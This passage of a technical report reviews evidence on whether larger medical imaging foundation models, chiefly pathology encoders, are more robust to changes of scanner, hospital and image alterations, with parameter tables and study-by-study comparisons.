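# Model Size and Robustness in Medical Imaging Foundation Models

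## Medical imaging foundation models, their sizes, and what robustness means

A medical imaging foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a large, broad collection of medical images and then reused for many tasks, such as grading a tumour, predicting a mutation or estimating how long a patient will survive. The approach suits medicine because hospitals hold far more images than experts have labelled. Expert annotation is slow and costly, and privacy rules restrict what hospitals can share. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reviews more than 150 studies of these models in pathology, radiology and ophthalmology. Most of the evidence on robustness comes from pathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope, and those findings may not hold for X-ray, CT or MRI.

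Over a few years, developers have enlarged these models from tens of millions of parameters (the learned weights of a network) to more than a billion, partly because they expected larger models to perform better on images from an unfamiliar hospital, scanner or staining laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether larger models do perform better on such images.

### Pretraining without labels, and reuse

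A foundation model's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most recent pathology encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into small square patches, convert each patch into a vector, and combine information across all the patches using a mechanism called attention. A digitised slide is far too large to process in one piece, so software first cuts it into tiles, often 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, one such tile gives 256 patches.

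Pretraining needs no diagnoses. In self-supervised learning the training signal comes from the images themselves, and DINOv2, the method behind most current pathology encoders, gets that signal by comparing two networks, a student and a teacher. Software makes two altered views of the same tile, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting its colours, and training pushes the student's output for one view towards the teacher's output for the other. Write t for the teacher's output, s for the student's, a subscript for the view, and H for cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The loss is then

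L = ½ [H(t₁, s₂) + H(t₂, s₁)].

Some patches are also hidden from the student, and a second loss penalises differences between its outputs and the teacher's at those positions. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's and receive no training signal of their own. After training on many millions of tiles, without labels such as "tumour", the model tends to produce similar embeddings for similar tissue.

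Researchers commonly reuse the encoder by freezing it, which leaves its weights unchanged, and training a simple classifier called a linear probe on its embeddings. For a yes-or-no question, the probe computes p = σ(w·z + b), where z is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The pathology encoder UNI2-h produces embeddings of 1,536 numbers, so its probe has 1,537 values to fit, while the encoder's 681 million weights stay fixed.

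Because a whole slide has so many tiles, a small trained module or a plain average merges the tile embeddings before the final classifier. Xu, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data*, counted as many as 70,121 tiles in a single slide from Providence, a US health network. Freezing saves computation and guards against overfitting when labelled slides are few. It also means any trace of a scanner or stain in the embeddings reaches every classifier built on them.

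### Size classes

Researchers label the standard sizes of vision transformers S (small), B (base), L (large), H (huge) and g or G (giant). A ViT-S, such as the pathology encoder in *DistillPath-KS16-HOpt0* (Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva), has about 22 million parameters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) lists 86 million for ViT-B, 307 million for ViT-L and 632 million for ViT-H. The documentation for Bioptimus' *H-Optimus* models gives 1.1 billion for ViT-g.

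In this report, small models have under 100 million parameters, mid-sized models about 100 to 700 million, and large models 1 billion or more. A ViT-L is therefore mid-sized, even though the "L" stands for "large". *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that includes UNI2-h and Virchow2 as having "billion-parameter architectures", though both have fewer than 700 million. The label matters for any claim that robustness levels off at mid-sized models, because UNI2-h and Virchow2 would count as large under that description.

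The parameter counts for five of the eight models in the table come from their developers. *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, by Filiot, Dop and colleagues, gives the counts for H0-mini and for Phikon-v2, an earlier model of which Filiot was also the lead author. The model cards for MahmoodLab's *UNI2-h* and Bioptimus' *H-optimus-0* and *H-optimus-1* give the other three. The counts for UNI, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are second-hand. The figures for UNI, Phikon-v2 and Virchow2 match the standard figures for their classes to the million, so they may describe the class rather than a count of each model's own weights. An error of a few million would not move any of them into another band.

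| Model | Class | Parameters | Band | Slides used in pretraining | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | ViT-B | 86 million | small | 6,093 | Filiot and colleagues |
| Phikon-v2 | ViT-L | 307 million | mid-sized | about 58,000 | Filiot and colleagues |
| UNI | ViT-L | 307 million | mid-sized | about 100,000 | Filiot and colleagues |
| Virchow2 | ViT-H | 632 million | mid-sized | 3.1 million | Filiot and colleagues; *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* |
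| UNI2-h | custom ViT-H | 681 million | mid-sized | over 350,000 | MahmoodLab |
| Prov-GigaPath | ViT-g | 1.1 billion | large | about 171,000 | Filiot and colleagues; *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* |
| H-optimus-0 | ViT-g | 1.1 billion | large | over 500,000 | Bioptimus |
| H-optimus-1 | ViT-g | 1.1 billion | large | over 1 million | Bioptimus |

H0-mini is a distilled model. Its developers trained it on 6,093 slides to reproduce the outputs of H-optimus-0, so it also depends indirectly on the half million slides used to train that model. Prov-GigaPath has a second network that combines tile embeddings into one slide embedding, but comparisons with other encoders often use only the tile encoder. An encoder with 8-pixel patches needs much more computation per tile than one with 16-pixel patches, even with nearly the same number of parameters. The table covers only pathology models,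 so its sizes don't show what is typical in radiology.

### One slide, two scanners

Broadly, robustness is how little a model's features or predictions change, or worsen, when medically irrelevant conditions change. Researchers use the term for several different measures, and a dataset from Thiringer and colleagues makes the differences between them easy to see. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides, each from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital, on five machines from three manufacturers. For example, images of the same slide from a Philips machine and a small Grundium scanner show the same tissue and stain, and differ only in the scanner used.

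One test of robustness is whether a slide's embedding stays the same when the slide is scanned on a different scanner. The usual measure is the cosine distance between the two embeddings a and b, 1 − (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 0 when they point in the same direction. A small distance can be misleading. Among the 14 encoders that Thiringer and colleagues tested, an old network trained on everyday photographs had some of the smallest distances, but only because it placed all the slides close together, whatever was on them. A matching test can detect this problem by counting how often a slide's nearest embedding, among all those from the other scanner, belongs to the same physical slide. For the Philips and Grundium pair, the encoder CONCHv1.5 found the right slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Both are ViT-L encoders, so their size class cannot explain the gap. CONCHv1.5 was trained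 on images paired with text, while Phikon-v2 was not. Between two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model, every encoder matched nearly all the slides.

Researchers can measure a model's stability under altered images without knowing the diagnosis. They can use rescanned slides, as here, or images that they have blurred, recoloured or otherwise changed by computer.

A hospital buying a model will care more about its accuracy on the hospital's own slides. This is domain generalisation, which means performance on sources absent from training. Thiringer and colleagues trained classifiers on a public American breast cancer collection, with slides from more than 40 sites, and tested them on the Stockholm slides. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All the vision transformers scored about equally well, and for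 most tasks the scanner made little difference.

But AUC depends only on the order of the cases. In an invented example, the Philips scan of a slide gets a probability of 0.56 for high-grade cancer and the Grundium scan gets 0.44, with all the other slides shifting down by a similar amount. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the patient is classified as having high-grade cancer on only one of the scanners. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Thiringer and colleagues found systematic shifts of this kind for most pairs of scanners. They also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently the five scans of a slide led to the same predicted class, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task.

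Someone who has only the two embeddings may also be able to tell which came from the Philips machine. When Thiringer and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a plane, most encoders trained on images alone produced separate clusters for separate scanners. Slides from different hospitals carry more such clues, because laboratories also differ in how they fix, cut and stain tissue. The hospital can then act as a confounder, a non-biological factor that a classifier uses as a sign of disease. If one hospital in the training data treats mostly advanced cancers, a classifier may associate that hospital's colours with high risk. The error doesn't show up on test slides from the same hospitals, but appears at a new site, where the link between colour and disease breaks.

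A model can have one of these properties without the others. Its embeddings may reveal which hospital a slide came from and still support accurate predictions, because a linear probe can give almost no weight to the directions in which hospitals differ. An encoder that maps every slide to nearly the same point hides the hospital, but it also hides the disease. Evidence that larger models do better on one of these measures is therefore only weak evidence about the others, which need their own tests.

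### Why developers expected size to help

The expectation that larger models would be more robust came partly from scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as developers increase model size, data and computation together. A network with more weights can represent more kinds of tissue and more variants of each, so in theory a new stain should affect it less. The need for more training data was another reason. Xu and colleagues argued that the standard public collection, about 30,000 slides, may be too small to reflect the variety and artefacts of clinical practice, so models built on it lose performance on slides from elsewhere. Larger collections and larger encoders have tended to be introduced together.

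Both views in the matching loss come from the same tile, and so share a scanner and a stain. The loss therefore does not train the encoder to discard the scanner's signature, except to the extent that the artificial colour changes resemble differences between real scanners. The argument from capacity does not settle whether a larger encoder would use its additional capacity to make finer distinctions between tissues, between laboratories, or both.

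The clearest early evidence that larger models are more robust came from tests on photographs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google Research compared vision transformers with ResNets, an older design built on convolutions. The models ranged from 23 to 965 million parameters, and each was pretrained on one of three collections, containing about 1.3 million images, about 12.8 million, or 300 million (JFT-300M). The team then trained every model further on the smallest collection and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs and three harder sets. The first contained images with 15 kinds of computer-generated damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The second showed familiar objects as paintings or embroidery. The third contained unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them.

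Among models pretrained on JFT-300M, larger ones made fewer errors on all of these sets, and the trend was consistent across up to two orders of magnitude in size. Transformers gained more from added parameters than ResNets did, but this advantage depended on the size of the pretraining set. With only 1.3 million pretraining images, transformers were less robust than ResNets of comparable size, and making them larger did not help. Pretraining on the middle collection made most transformers more robust, but their robustness still did not improve faster with size than that of the ResNets.

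The one sign of a ceiling came from tests against a strong adversarial attack, in which an attacker computes tiny changes to an image to cause an error. In these tests, the gains from larger models diminished beyond about 300 million parameters, even after pretraining on JFT-300M. The team did not include ViT-H, so the models well above 300 million parameters were ResNets. A deliberate attack is also a poor proxy for a change of scanner.

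It is uncertain how far these findings apply to medicine. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured accuracy on the harder images, and models that did better on clean photographs generally did better on those too, so some of the gain may come from better classification overall rather than a smaller drop in accuracy under changed conditions. They also retrained their models for the task, whereas pathologists' tools mostly keep the encoder frozen. Their largest transformer had 632 million parameters, so they did not test the step to 1.1 billion.

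It is also hard to say what tissue dataset would be equivalent to JFT-300M. Xu and colleagues pretrained Prov-GigaPath on 1.38 billion tiles, several times the number of images in JFT-300M. But those tiles came from 171,189 slides, or roughly 8,000 tiles per slide, and all the tiles from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner. A model learning to ignore scanner differences therefore has far fewer independent examples than tiles.

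Robustness may keep rising with model size, as it did for photographs, provided that the pretraining collection is large and varied enough. Or it may level off at mid-sized models and from there depend on which images developers collect and how they train on them. Data matter in both of these competing views, so showing that they matter is not enough to decide between the two.

Comparisons of released models give the second answer some support. Thiringer and colleagues concluded that robustness to scanners is not a simple function of model size, training data scale or how recent a model is. But their 14 encoders also differed in data and training, which could hide a real benefit of scale. Accuracy shows a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (2026) ranked the 1.1-billion-parameter Prov-GigaPath only ninth, while H0-mini and another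 86-million-parameter encoder matched or beat it. These results concern performance, and a model that predicts survival well on average can still give different predictions on different scanners.

An experiment could distinguish between the two answers. Researchers would pretrain two encoders, one with 300 million parameters and one with 1.1 billion, on the same varied slides using the same method, then test both on slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. The larger encoder should perform clearly better if robustness keeps rising with size, and about as well as the smaller one if robustness levels off.

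## Experiments that change model size and hold the rest fixed

Several teams have compared two or more sizes of one model while keeping the pretraining images and method the same or nearly so. Most of them worked with X-rays, CT and other radiology images, so their findings may not carry over to tissue slides. Most also did not test the models on images from an unfamiliar hospital, and a larger encoder that scores higher on familiar images is not necessarily more robust.

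### Larger networks on unfamiliar X-rays, mammograms and skin photographs

The strongest result in favour of larger models is also the oldest. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ResNets of several sizes on three medical tasks and tested them, without further adjustment, on data from other sources. The smallest network, R50x1, has 24 million parameters. The largest, R101x3, has 380 million, with about twice as many layers, each three times as wide. They used three versions of each network, pretrained on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million labelled everyday photographs. These three collections are much the same as those Bhojanapalli and colleagues used.

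For chest X-rays, the team trained on CheXpert, a large public collection, and tested on a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection from a different hospital. For breast cancer, they trained on British screening mammograms and tested on mammograms from one American hospital. For skin disease, they trained on photographs from a remote dermatology service and tested on photographs from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the usual conditions were cancers rather than eczema and psoriasis.

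The best and worst networks differed by about 1 point of AUC (on a scale where 100 is perfect) on CheXpert's own test images, but by over 4 points on the NIH images. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well at the hospital that supplied the training data and still perform quite differently at another.

However, the 4-point gap cannot be attributed to size alone, because the small network was pretrained on 1.3 million photographs and the large one on 300 million. The results for the smallest and largest networks and the team's baseline, a standard ResNet, allow a closer comparison. The drop in the last column is the CheXpert score minus the NIH score.

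| Network | Pretraining photographs | CheXpert AUC | NIH AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet, same size as R50x1 | 1.3 million | 76.2 | 75.0 | 1.2 |
| R50x1 (24 million parameters) | 1.3 million | 76.5 | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| R50x1 | 14 million | 76.8 | 74.7 | 2.1 |
| R50x1 | 300 million | 76.6 | 75.5 | 1.1 |
| R101x3 (380 million parameters) | 1.3 million | 76.9 | 75.6 | 1.3 |
| R101x3 | 14 million | 77.2 | 76.4 | 0.8 |
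| R101x3 | 300 million | 77.4 | 76.9 | 0.5 |

The best network scores 4.1 points higher than the worst on the NIH images. Enlarging the network first adds 2.8 points, and the extra photographs then add 1.3. Adding the photographs first brings 2.7 points, and enlarging the network then adds 1.4. Size therefore accounts for roughly a third to two thirds of the gap, depending on the order, and each change adds less once the other has been made. The larger network helped most on NIH X-rays when the pretraining collection was smallest, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that adding parameters to transformers improved robustness on photographs only after pretraining on a large enough collection.

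The standard ResNet scored 2.2 points higher than R50x1 on the NIH images, although the two networks are the same size, were pretrained on the same 1.3 million photographs, and differ mainly in how they normalise the signals between their layers. The largest network pretrained on those photographs scored only 0.6 points higher than the standard ResNet, and moving to 300 million photographs added another 1.3. Part of the apparent benefit of size on X-rays may therefore come from regaining performance that the small R50x1 had lost through its design.

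### A higher score and a smaller drop

A larger encoder can be more accurate on average without being more robust. Suppose it raises the AUC by one point both at the hospital that supplied the training data and at a new hospital. Its predictions improve at both, but the drop in AUC between the two hospitals stays the same, so in that sense its robustness hasn't changed. If the AUC rises only at the original hospital, the drop grows. A team that tests only on images from the original hospital can't distinguish these cases.

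The study by Mustafa and colleagues still matters because it measured scores on both the original source and the new one. Comparing R50x1 with R101x3 at each pretraining size gives three pairs for each of the three tasks. The larger network, R101x3, scored higher on the new source in all nine pairs. In eight of them it also gained more on the new source than on the original one, so the drop between sources shrank. The exception was skin disease with 14 million pretraining photographs, where the larger network gained 2.1 points of accuracy on the original source and 1.1 on the new one.

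The improvement seems to come from more than better classification in general. An intermediate network, R101x1, has the depth of the largest and the width of the smallest. After pretraining on 14 million photographs, R50x1 scored 76.8 on CheXpert and R101x1 scored 76.9. On the NIH images, R101x1 scored 75.4 and R50x1 scored 74.7. The deeper network kept more of its performance at the new hospital even though it had almost no advantage at the old one.

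For mammograms, though, the remaining drop was far larger than the effect of size. With the largest pretraining collection, R50x1 fell from 86.7 on British mammograms to 73.2 on American ones, and R101x3 fell from 87.1 to 74.5. R101x3 has sixteen times as many parameters, but its drop was only about 1 point smaller. Some of the drop was unrelated to the scanner, since the American data also differed in age, ethnicity, cancer rate and screening practice, and earlier work had found that radiologists did worse on those cases too. The team also found that size had little effect on calibration, the reliability of the predicted probabilities, for X-rays and mammograms.

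Each task also had only one new source. The team repeated training several times, which shows how much the scores vary from run to run, but results from one NIH collection can't show how much the benefit would vary across other hospitals.

The study is now dated. Its networks were convolutional and were pretrained on labelled everyday photographs rather than medical images. The team adjusted all the weights for each task, whereas users of current medical encoders often freeze them. The largest network was mid-sized by present standards. A version with nearly a billion parameters existed, but the team's hardware could not run it on high-resolution medical images. The results are good evidence that going from 24 to 380 million parameters can help under distribution shift, but they do not show whether going to a billion would help.

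### Medical encoders pretrained without labels

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BioVFM-21M*, ran a size experiment much closer to current practice. They pretrained encoders of 5 to 303 million parameters on the same 2.45 million images, which covered many kinds of scan and parts of the body. They did this once with DINOv2 and once with masked autoencoding, which hides part of an image and trains the network to reconstruct it. They then trained linear probes on 12 small diagnostic benchmarks, ranging from chest X-rays to retinal images.

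Mean AUC rose by 2.1% with DINOv2 and by 2.3% with masked autoencoding, which is modest given that the largest encoder had about 55 times as many parameters as the smallest. The gains varied widely between tasks. AUC rose by 4.65% on ChestMNIST, a benchmark of chest X-rays, but stopped improving at 21.7 million parameters on the RetinaMNIST benchmark.

To compare tasks, the team fitted a curve y = eᵇxᵃ to the results, where y is performance, x is model size and b sets the curve's overall height. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope a, so a larger a means the same proportional increase in size brings a larger proportional gain in performance. The slopes differed more than 40-fold between tasks, but their order was fairly stable. The same five benchmarks gained most from size with both pretraining methods, which suggests that the differences came from the tasks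 rather than from chance in one set of training runs.

The team looked for benchmark features that correlated with steep slopes. Increasing model size helped more on benchmarks with more samples, more overlap between classes, and more redundant information in the images. These correlations come from only 12 benchmarks. The type of scan predicted the slope poorly, since two chest X-ray benchmarks had different slopes.

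The average slope was 0.0088 for DINOv2 and 0.0191 for masked autoencoding. If these slopes relate AUC to parameter count, a 55-fold increase in parameters should raise AUC by about 3.6% and 8%, well above the gains that the team reported. The slopes are therefore more reliable for ranking the methods than for predicting gains. A steep slope can also reflect weak performance at small sizes. Masked autoencoding gained more from each increase in size, but DINOv2 was the better encoder over the whole range that the team tested, with better results on almost every benchmark and an average advantage of 1.7%.

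Liu, Zhou and colleagues also released a 630-million-parameter model, which reached a mean AUC of 94.40 and beat several earlier medical encoders. They had pretrained it on 21 million images, so its lead can't be attributed to model size alone. In a separate comparison with model size fixed, they found that increasing the variety of images helped more than increasing their number.

None of these results measures performance at an unfamiliar hospital. The BioVFM-21M collection excludes the benchmarks' sources, which guards against inflated scores. But a probe trained on a benchmark's labelled images can adapt to that benchmark's scanner and patients before it is tested on more images of the same kind. A finished classifier normally can't adapt to a new hospital in this way. Many papers call a dataset "unseen" because it was absent from pretraining, which is a much weaker condition than absence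 from every stage of training.

The gain from size can also be small next to the gain from better training. In *Empirical Analysis of Scaling Vision Foundation Models for Chest X-rays*, Al Mahrooqi, Munjal and colleagues (2026) adapted DINOv2 to chest X-rays and released the resulting encoder, CXformer, in two sizes, with 22 million and 87 million parameters. The smaller version reached a mean AUC of 83.28% on CheXpert. The larger one reached 84%, about 0.7 points more with four times as many parameters. The smaller version had reached only 80.46% with DINOv2's original settings. The team raised that by 2.8 points by adding registers (extra input vectors that correspond to no patch of the image), centring the teacher's outputs, and adjusting the number of attention heads.

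Al Mahrooqi and colleagues conclude that training optimisations matter more than model size. That is fair for their two models, but both are small, and a weak gain between 22 and 87 million parameters does not show that a 300-million-parameter version would gain little. The size comparison uses CheXpert scores, so it measures accuracy rather than robustness. Better training could have made the small model more robust too, or it could have raised only its CheXpert score.

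### Three sizes of DINOv3 across medical tasks

DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, was trained on 1.7 billion everyday images and has 7 billion parameters in its largest version. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the much smaller S, B and L versions, which have about 22, 86 and 300 million parameters. They kept each encoder frozen and trained only simple modules on top, with the same protocol for all three sizes. Unlike the BioVFM encoders, these three did not learn independently from raw images. *DaX* (2026), a paper on a new pathology encoder, lists the L version as a distilled model, like H0-mini. The comparison therefore shows how useful compressed copies of different sizes are, and may understate the value of size in ordinary pretraining.

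The table shows selected results. IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers. Dice is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. The neuron score counts errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 conditions (NIH) | AUC | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.787 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUC | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
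| Chest CT, 18 abnormalities | AUC | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| Capsule endoscopy | Accuracy | 76.4% | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Phases of surgery on video | Accuracy | 76.2% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Surgical instruments by type | IoU | 39.9% | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| Head and neck tumours, CT with PET | Dice | 40.1% | 39.5% | 30.9% |
| Neurons under the electron microscope | Error | 8.97 | 5.08 | 2.77 |

The L version was far better than the S version at outlining surgical instruments, and its error on neurons was less than a third as large. But that error, 2.77, was still well above the roughly 1 achieved by conventional segmentation methods. For tumours on combined CT and PET, the largest version was clearly the worst. Classification scores mostly changed by a point or two with size, and some fell.

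Which model size performs better can depend on the measure. On the NIH chest X-rays, AUC rose slightly from S to L while accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.7%. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that performance does not reliably increase with model size in medicine. Their results support this only for frozen encoders pretrained on photographs, which may be unable to use their extra capacity on medical images because they were not trained on any.

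One part of the benchmark did test models on tissue slides from unfamiliar sources. The team trained tumour detectors on Camelyon16, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, then tested them on 324 Camelyon17 slides from medical centres absent from Camelyon16. On Camelyon16's own test slides, the S version was right 84.7% of the time and the B version 80.0%. On slides from the new centres, accuracy fell to 76.1% for S and 71.0% for B.

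The smaller encoder was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the larger one on both the original collection and the slides from the new centres. Between the two collections, accuracy fell by 8.6 points for the smaller encoder and 9.0 for the larger, so they were about equally robust on this measure. Both encoders detected a larger share of the tumour slides at the new centres but also raised many more false alarms. This could reflect a general upward shift in the predicted probabilities, like the shifts between scanners that Thiringer and colleagues found, although the two collections also contain different mixes of slides.

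In the same test, the accuracy of the pathology encoder UNI dropped from 95.1% to 93.7%, and that of CONCH, also a pathology encoder, dropped from 94.4% to 93.9%. *DaX* lists CONCH at 90 million parameters, about the size of the DINOv3 B version, yet CONCH lost only half a percentage point while the B version lost nine. Encoders of nearly the same size can therefore differ far more in robustness than the two DINOv3 sizes did. This comparison does not isolate a cause, because CONCH and the B version differ in many ways besides the type of image they learned from.

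### From 72 million to 1.2 billion parameters on CT scans

The models in the studies above have well under a billion parameters. Wu, Zhuang and Chen (2024) exceeded that size in *Large-Scale 3D Medical Image Pre-training with Geometric Context Priors*, using VoCo, a pretraining method for three-dimensional scans. They pretrained three sizes of Swin transformer, which applies attention within local windows, on the same 160,000 CT volumes. Each step up doubled the network's width and so roughly quadrupled its parameters, from 72 million to 290 million to 1.2 billion.

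VoCo makes use of the fact that organs lie in much the same arrangement in everyone. Software divides a scan into a grid of blocks, then cuts out another block at a random position. The network must work out how far the random block overlaps each block in the grid. Write yᵢ for the true overlap with block i, as a fraction, and sᵢ for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two blocks. For n blocks, the main part of the loss is

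L = −(1/n) Σ log(1 − |yᵢ − sᵢ|),

which is smallest when the similarities match the overlaps. To do well, the network has to recognise which part of the body it is looking at. The team combined this with other losses and with training on organ outlines, some of which other models had generated.

They then fine-tuned the models on each of many tasks. On seven common datasets of organ outlines, the pretrained models had the following Dice scores.

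| Dataset | Fewer than 50 cases for fine-tuning | 72 million | 290 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | yes | 86.64 | 86.05 | 86.21 |
| AMOS22 | no | 90.86 | 89.43 | 88.79 |
| WORD | no | 86.88 | 86.77 | 86.12 |
| FLARE22 | yes | 92.17 | 92.37 | 92.65 |
| FLARE23 | no | 90.34 | 91.56 | 92.30 |
| TotalSegmentator | no | 84.84 | 85.27 | 86.18 |
| AbdomenAtlas | no | 90.38 | 90.90 | 91.41 |

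The largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored highest on four of the seven datasets, and the smallest, with 72 million, scored highest on the other three. On average, the largest scored 0.2 points higher than the smallest, and nearly all of that gain came from the step above 290 million parameters. On TotalSegmentator, which has about 1,200 cases and 104 structures to outline, the score rose at every step. In a separate task with about 50,000 chest CT cases, the AUC for 18 findings also rose at every step, from 71.3 to 73.7.

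Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit when there are few labelled cases. The smallest model did best on BTCV, which has only 24 cases for fine-tuning. Results without pretraining support this explanation, since the largest model trained only on BTCV scored 3.4 points below the smallest. Pretraining cut that gap to 0.4 points. The explanation also fits with Mustafa and colleagues' finding that their largest ResNet needed only 41% of the CheXpert training data to match the standard one, because 41% was still tens of thousands of X-rays.

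Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though. FLARE22 also has fewer than 50 cases, and the largest model did best on it. AMOS22 has more cases, yet the largest model scored 2 points below the smallest on it. The team recommends larger models for tasks with many labelled cases, body parts or classes, but warns that this may not hold everywhere.

The comparison between the models with 290 million and 1.2 billion parameters comes close to testing whether robustness levels off at mid-sized models, and both were pretrained on the same scans. But the team fine-tuned and tested the models on the same collections. All seven collections in the table had also contributed scans to the pretraining set, although the team kept validation and test cases out of it. The scores therefore show how well the models learned familiar collections. One task in the size comparison, aligning brain MRI scans,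 used a type of image absent from pretraining, and the smallest model did best on it. But that is a single task, again with fine-tuning, and CT and MRI differ much more than two hospitals' CT scanners do.

Barmperis, Menegaki and colleagues (2026), in *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models*, trained ten networks on 300 labelled abdominal CT scans with a common training recipe, then tested them without retraining on data from a new source, TotalSegmentator. These are not foundation models, because each learned a single task from a small labelled set. The ten include two versions of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, and one version has a deeper encoder built from residual blocks, so the comparison is of designs as much as of sizes.

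The ten networks ranked in much the same order on the new scans as on the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a network that is more accurate on familiar scans will usually be more accurate elsewhere, which helps when choosing between networks. But the correlation doesn't measure robustness, because the order can stay the same whether every network loses 1 point or 20.

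### How many of these studies tested size under distribution shift

Five studies compared sizes of a pretrained model, not counting the CT segmentation networks, which had no broad pretraining. Only two of the five clearly tested finished classifiers of different sizes on data from a source absent from the classifiers' training. Mustafa and colleagues tested three tasks and found that larger models did better. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested one task and found no benefit from using the B version instead of the S version. These results need not conflict, because Mustafa and colleagues tested models with up to 380 million parameters and adjusted all the weights, while Liu, Chen and colleagues compared two small frozen encoders on a type of image that suited neither. Neither study pretrained its models on medical images or tested models with close to a billion parameters.

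The other three experiments give evidence about accuracy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found small average gains up to 303 million parameters, Al Mahrooqi and colleagues found almost none between two small models, and Wu and colleagues, who tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, found gains on some tasks and losses on others. If accuracy on familiar images is a rough guide to accuracy elsewhere, these results make it less likely that a larger model would do much better at a new hospital. They don't rule out a large benefit, because the gap on the NIH X-rays was about four times the gap on CheXpert.

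### Several sizes from one pathology developer

Pathology has more evidence on robustness than any other branch of medical imaging, yet the only size comparison above that used tissue slides from new centres compared two encoders trained on photographs. According to *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), most pathology encoders are ViT-L models, and developers often release a smaller ViT-S or ViT-B alongside the main one because of limited computing power. Models from the same developer are more likely to share slides and training methods than models from different developers, so these releases are the natural place to look for a controlled comparison of pathology encoders.

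Comparing models that share a name does not always test the effect of size. *DaX* lists both Virchow and its successor Virchow2 as 632-million-parameter ViT-H encoders, but Virchow2 was trained on about twice as many slides (3.1 million against 1.5 million) and at four magnifications instead of one. Any difference in robustness between the two would therefore come from the data or the training, not size. Testing the effect of size would require comparing Virchow2 with a larger or smaller version pretrained on the same slides. A version made by distillation, as H0-mini was from H-optimus-0, would not isolate size either, because it learns from the larger model's outputs.

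The amount of pretraining data could also affect whether such a comparison finds a benefit from model size. *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models* (2024) reports clear benefits from more data for a ViT-S, and cites earlier work on photographs in which larger models gained more when the pretraining collection was larger. A pathology developer who enlarged an encoder without adding slides might therefore see little improvement and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that size does not matter. Enlarging both would show only their combined effect, as on the NIH X-rays. Separating the two effects requires at least four encoders, a smaller and a larger one pretrained on each of two slide collections of different sizes, and test slides from a hospital that contributed to neither collection.

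## Tests with artificially altered images and deliberately dissimilar data

In pathology, the most direct claim that robustness stops rising with size comes from a comparison of finished models, not a controlled experiment on size. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology encoders and two ResNets. They altered the test images in eleven ways. In a second test, they held back whole groups of similar images so that each classifier was tested on tissue unlike its training data. They conclude that robustness improves up to about 300 to 600 million parameters and then levels off. They argue that developers should now prioritize data quality, multimodal information and domain alignment over parameter count.

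According to the team, Hibou-B, Hibou-L, Phikon, Phikon-v2, EXAONEPath and UNI have between 80 and 300 million parameters. Virchow, Virchow2 and UNI2-h are bigger but still mid-sized, and Prov-GigaPath, H-optimus-0 and H-optimus-1 are large. In its list of models, the team uses "mid-sized" for the group from 80 to 300 million, part of which falls in the small band, but in the abstract it uses the term for Virchow2 and UNI2-h.

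The team kept every encoder frozen and trained a linear probe for each of four yes-or-no tasks on small image patches. On NCT, a bowel tissue dataset, the probe separates tumour from everything else. On PANDA it separates prostate cancer from benign tissue, and on PatchCamelyon it detects breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. PanNuke covers several organs, and a patch counts as tumour if it contains at least five cancerous nuclei and as normal if it contains none. All these tasks are simpler than diagnosing a whole slide.

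### Searching for the most damaging alteration

The Warwick team used a toolbox that Foote, Asif and colleagues (2022) introduced in *REET*. For each image, the toolbox searches for the version of an alteration that most reduces the model's performance. A simpler test would blur every image by the same amount and measure accuracy again.

Every alteration T has settings φ, such as an angle for rotation, a radius for blur or a set of stain coefficients, and one setting φ₀ leaves the image unchanged. The user chooses a budget ε, which limits how far the settings may move from φ₀. For an image x with true label y, the toolbox then looks for

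max L(f(T(x; φ)), y), subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε,

where f is the encoder with its probe, L is the loss (how wrong the prediction is) and d is the distance between settings. With a rotation budget of 10 degrees, for instance, it would look for the angle between −10 and +10 degrees at which the prediction is worst.

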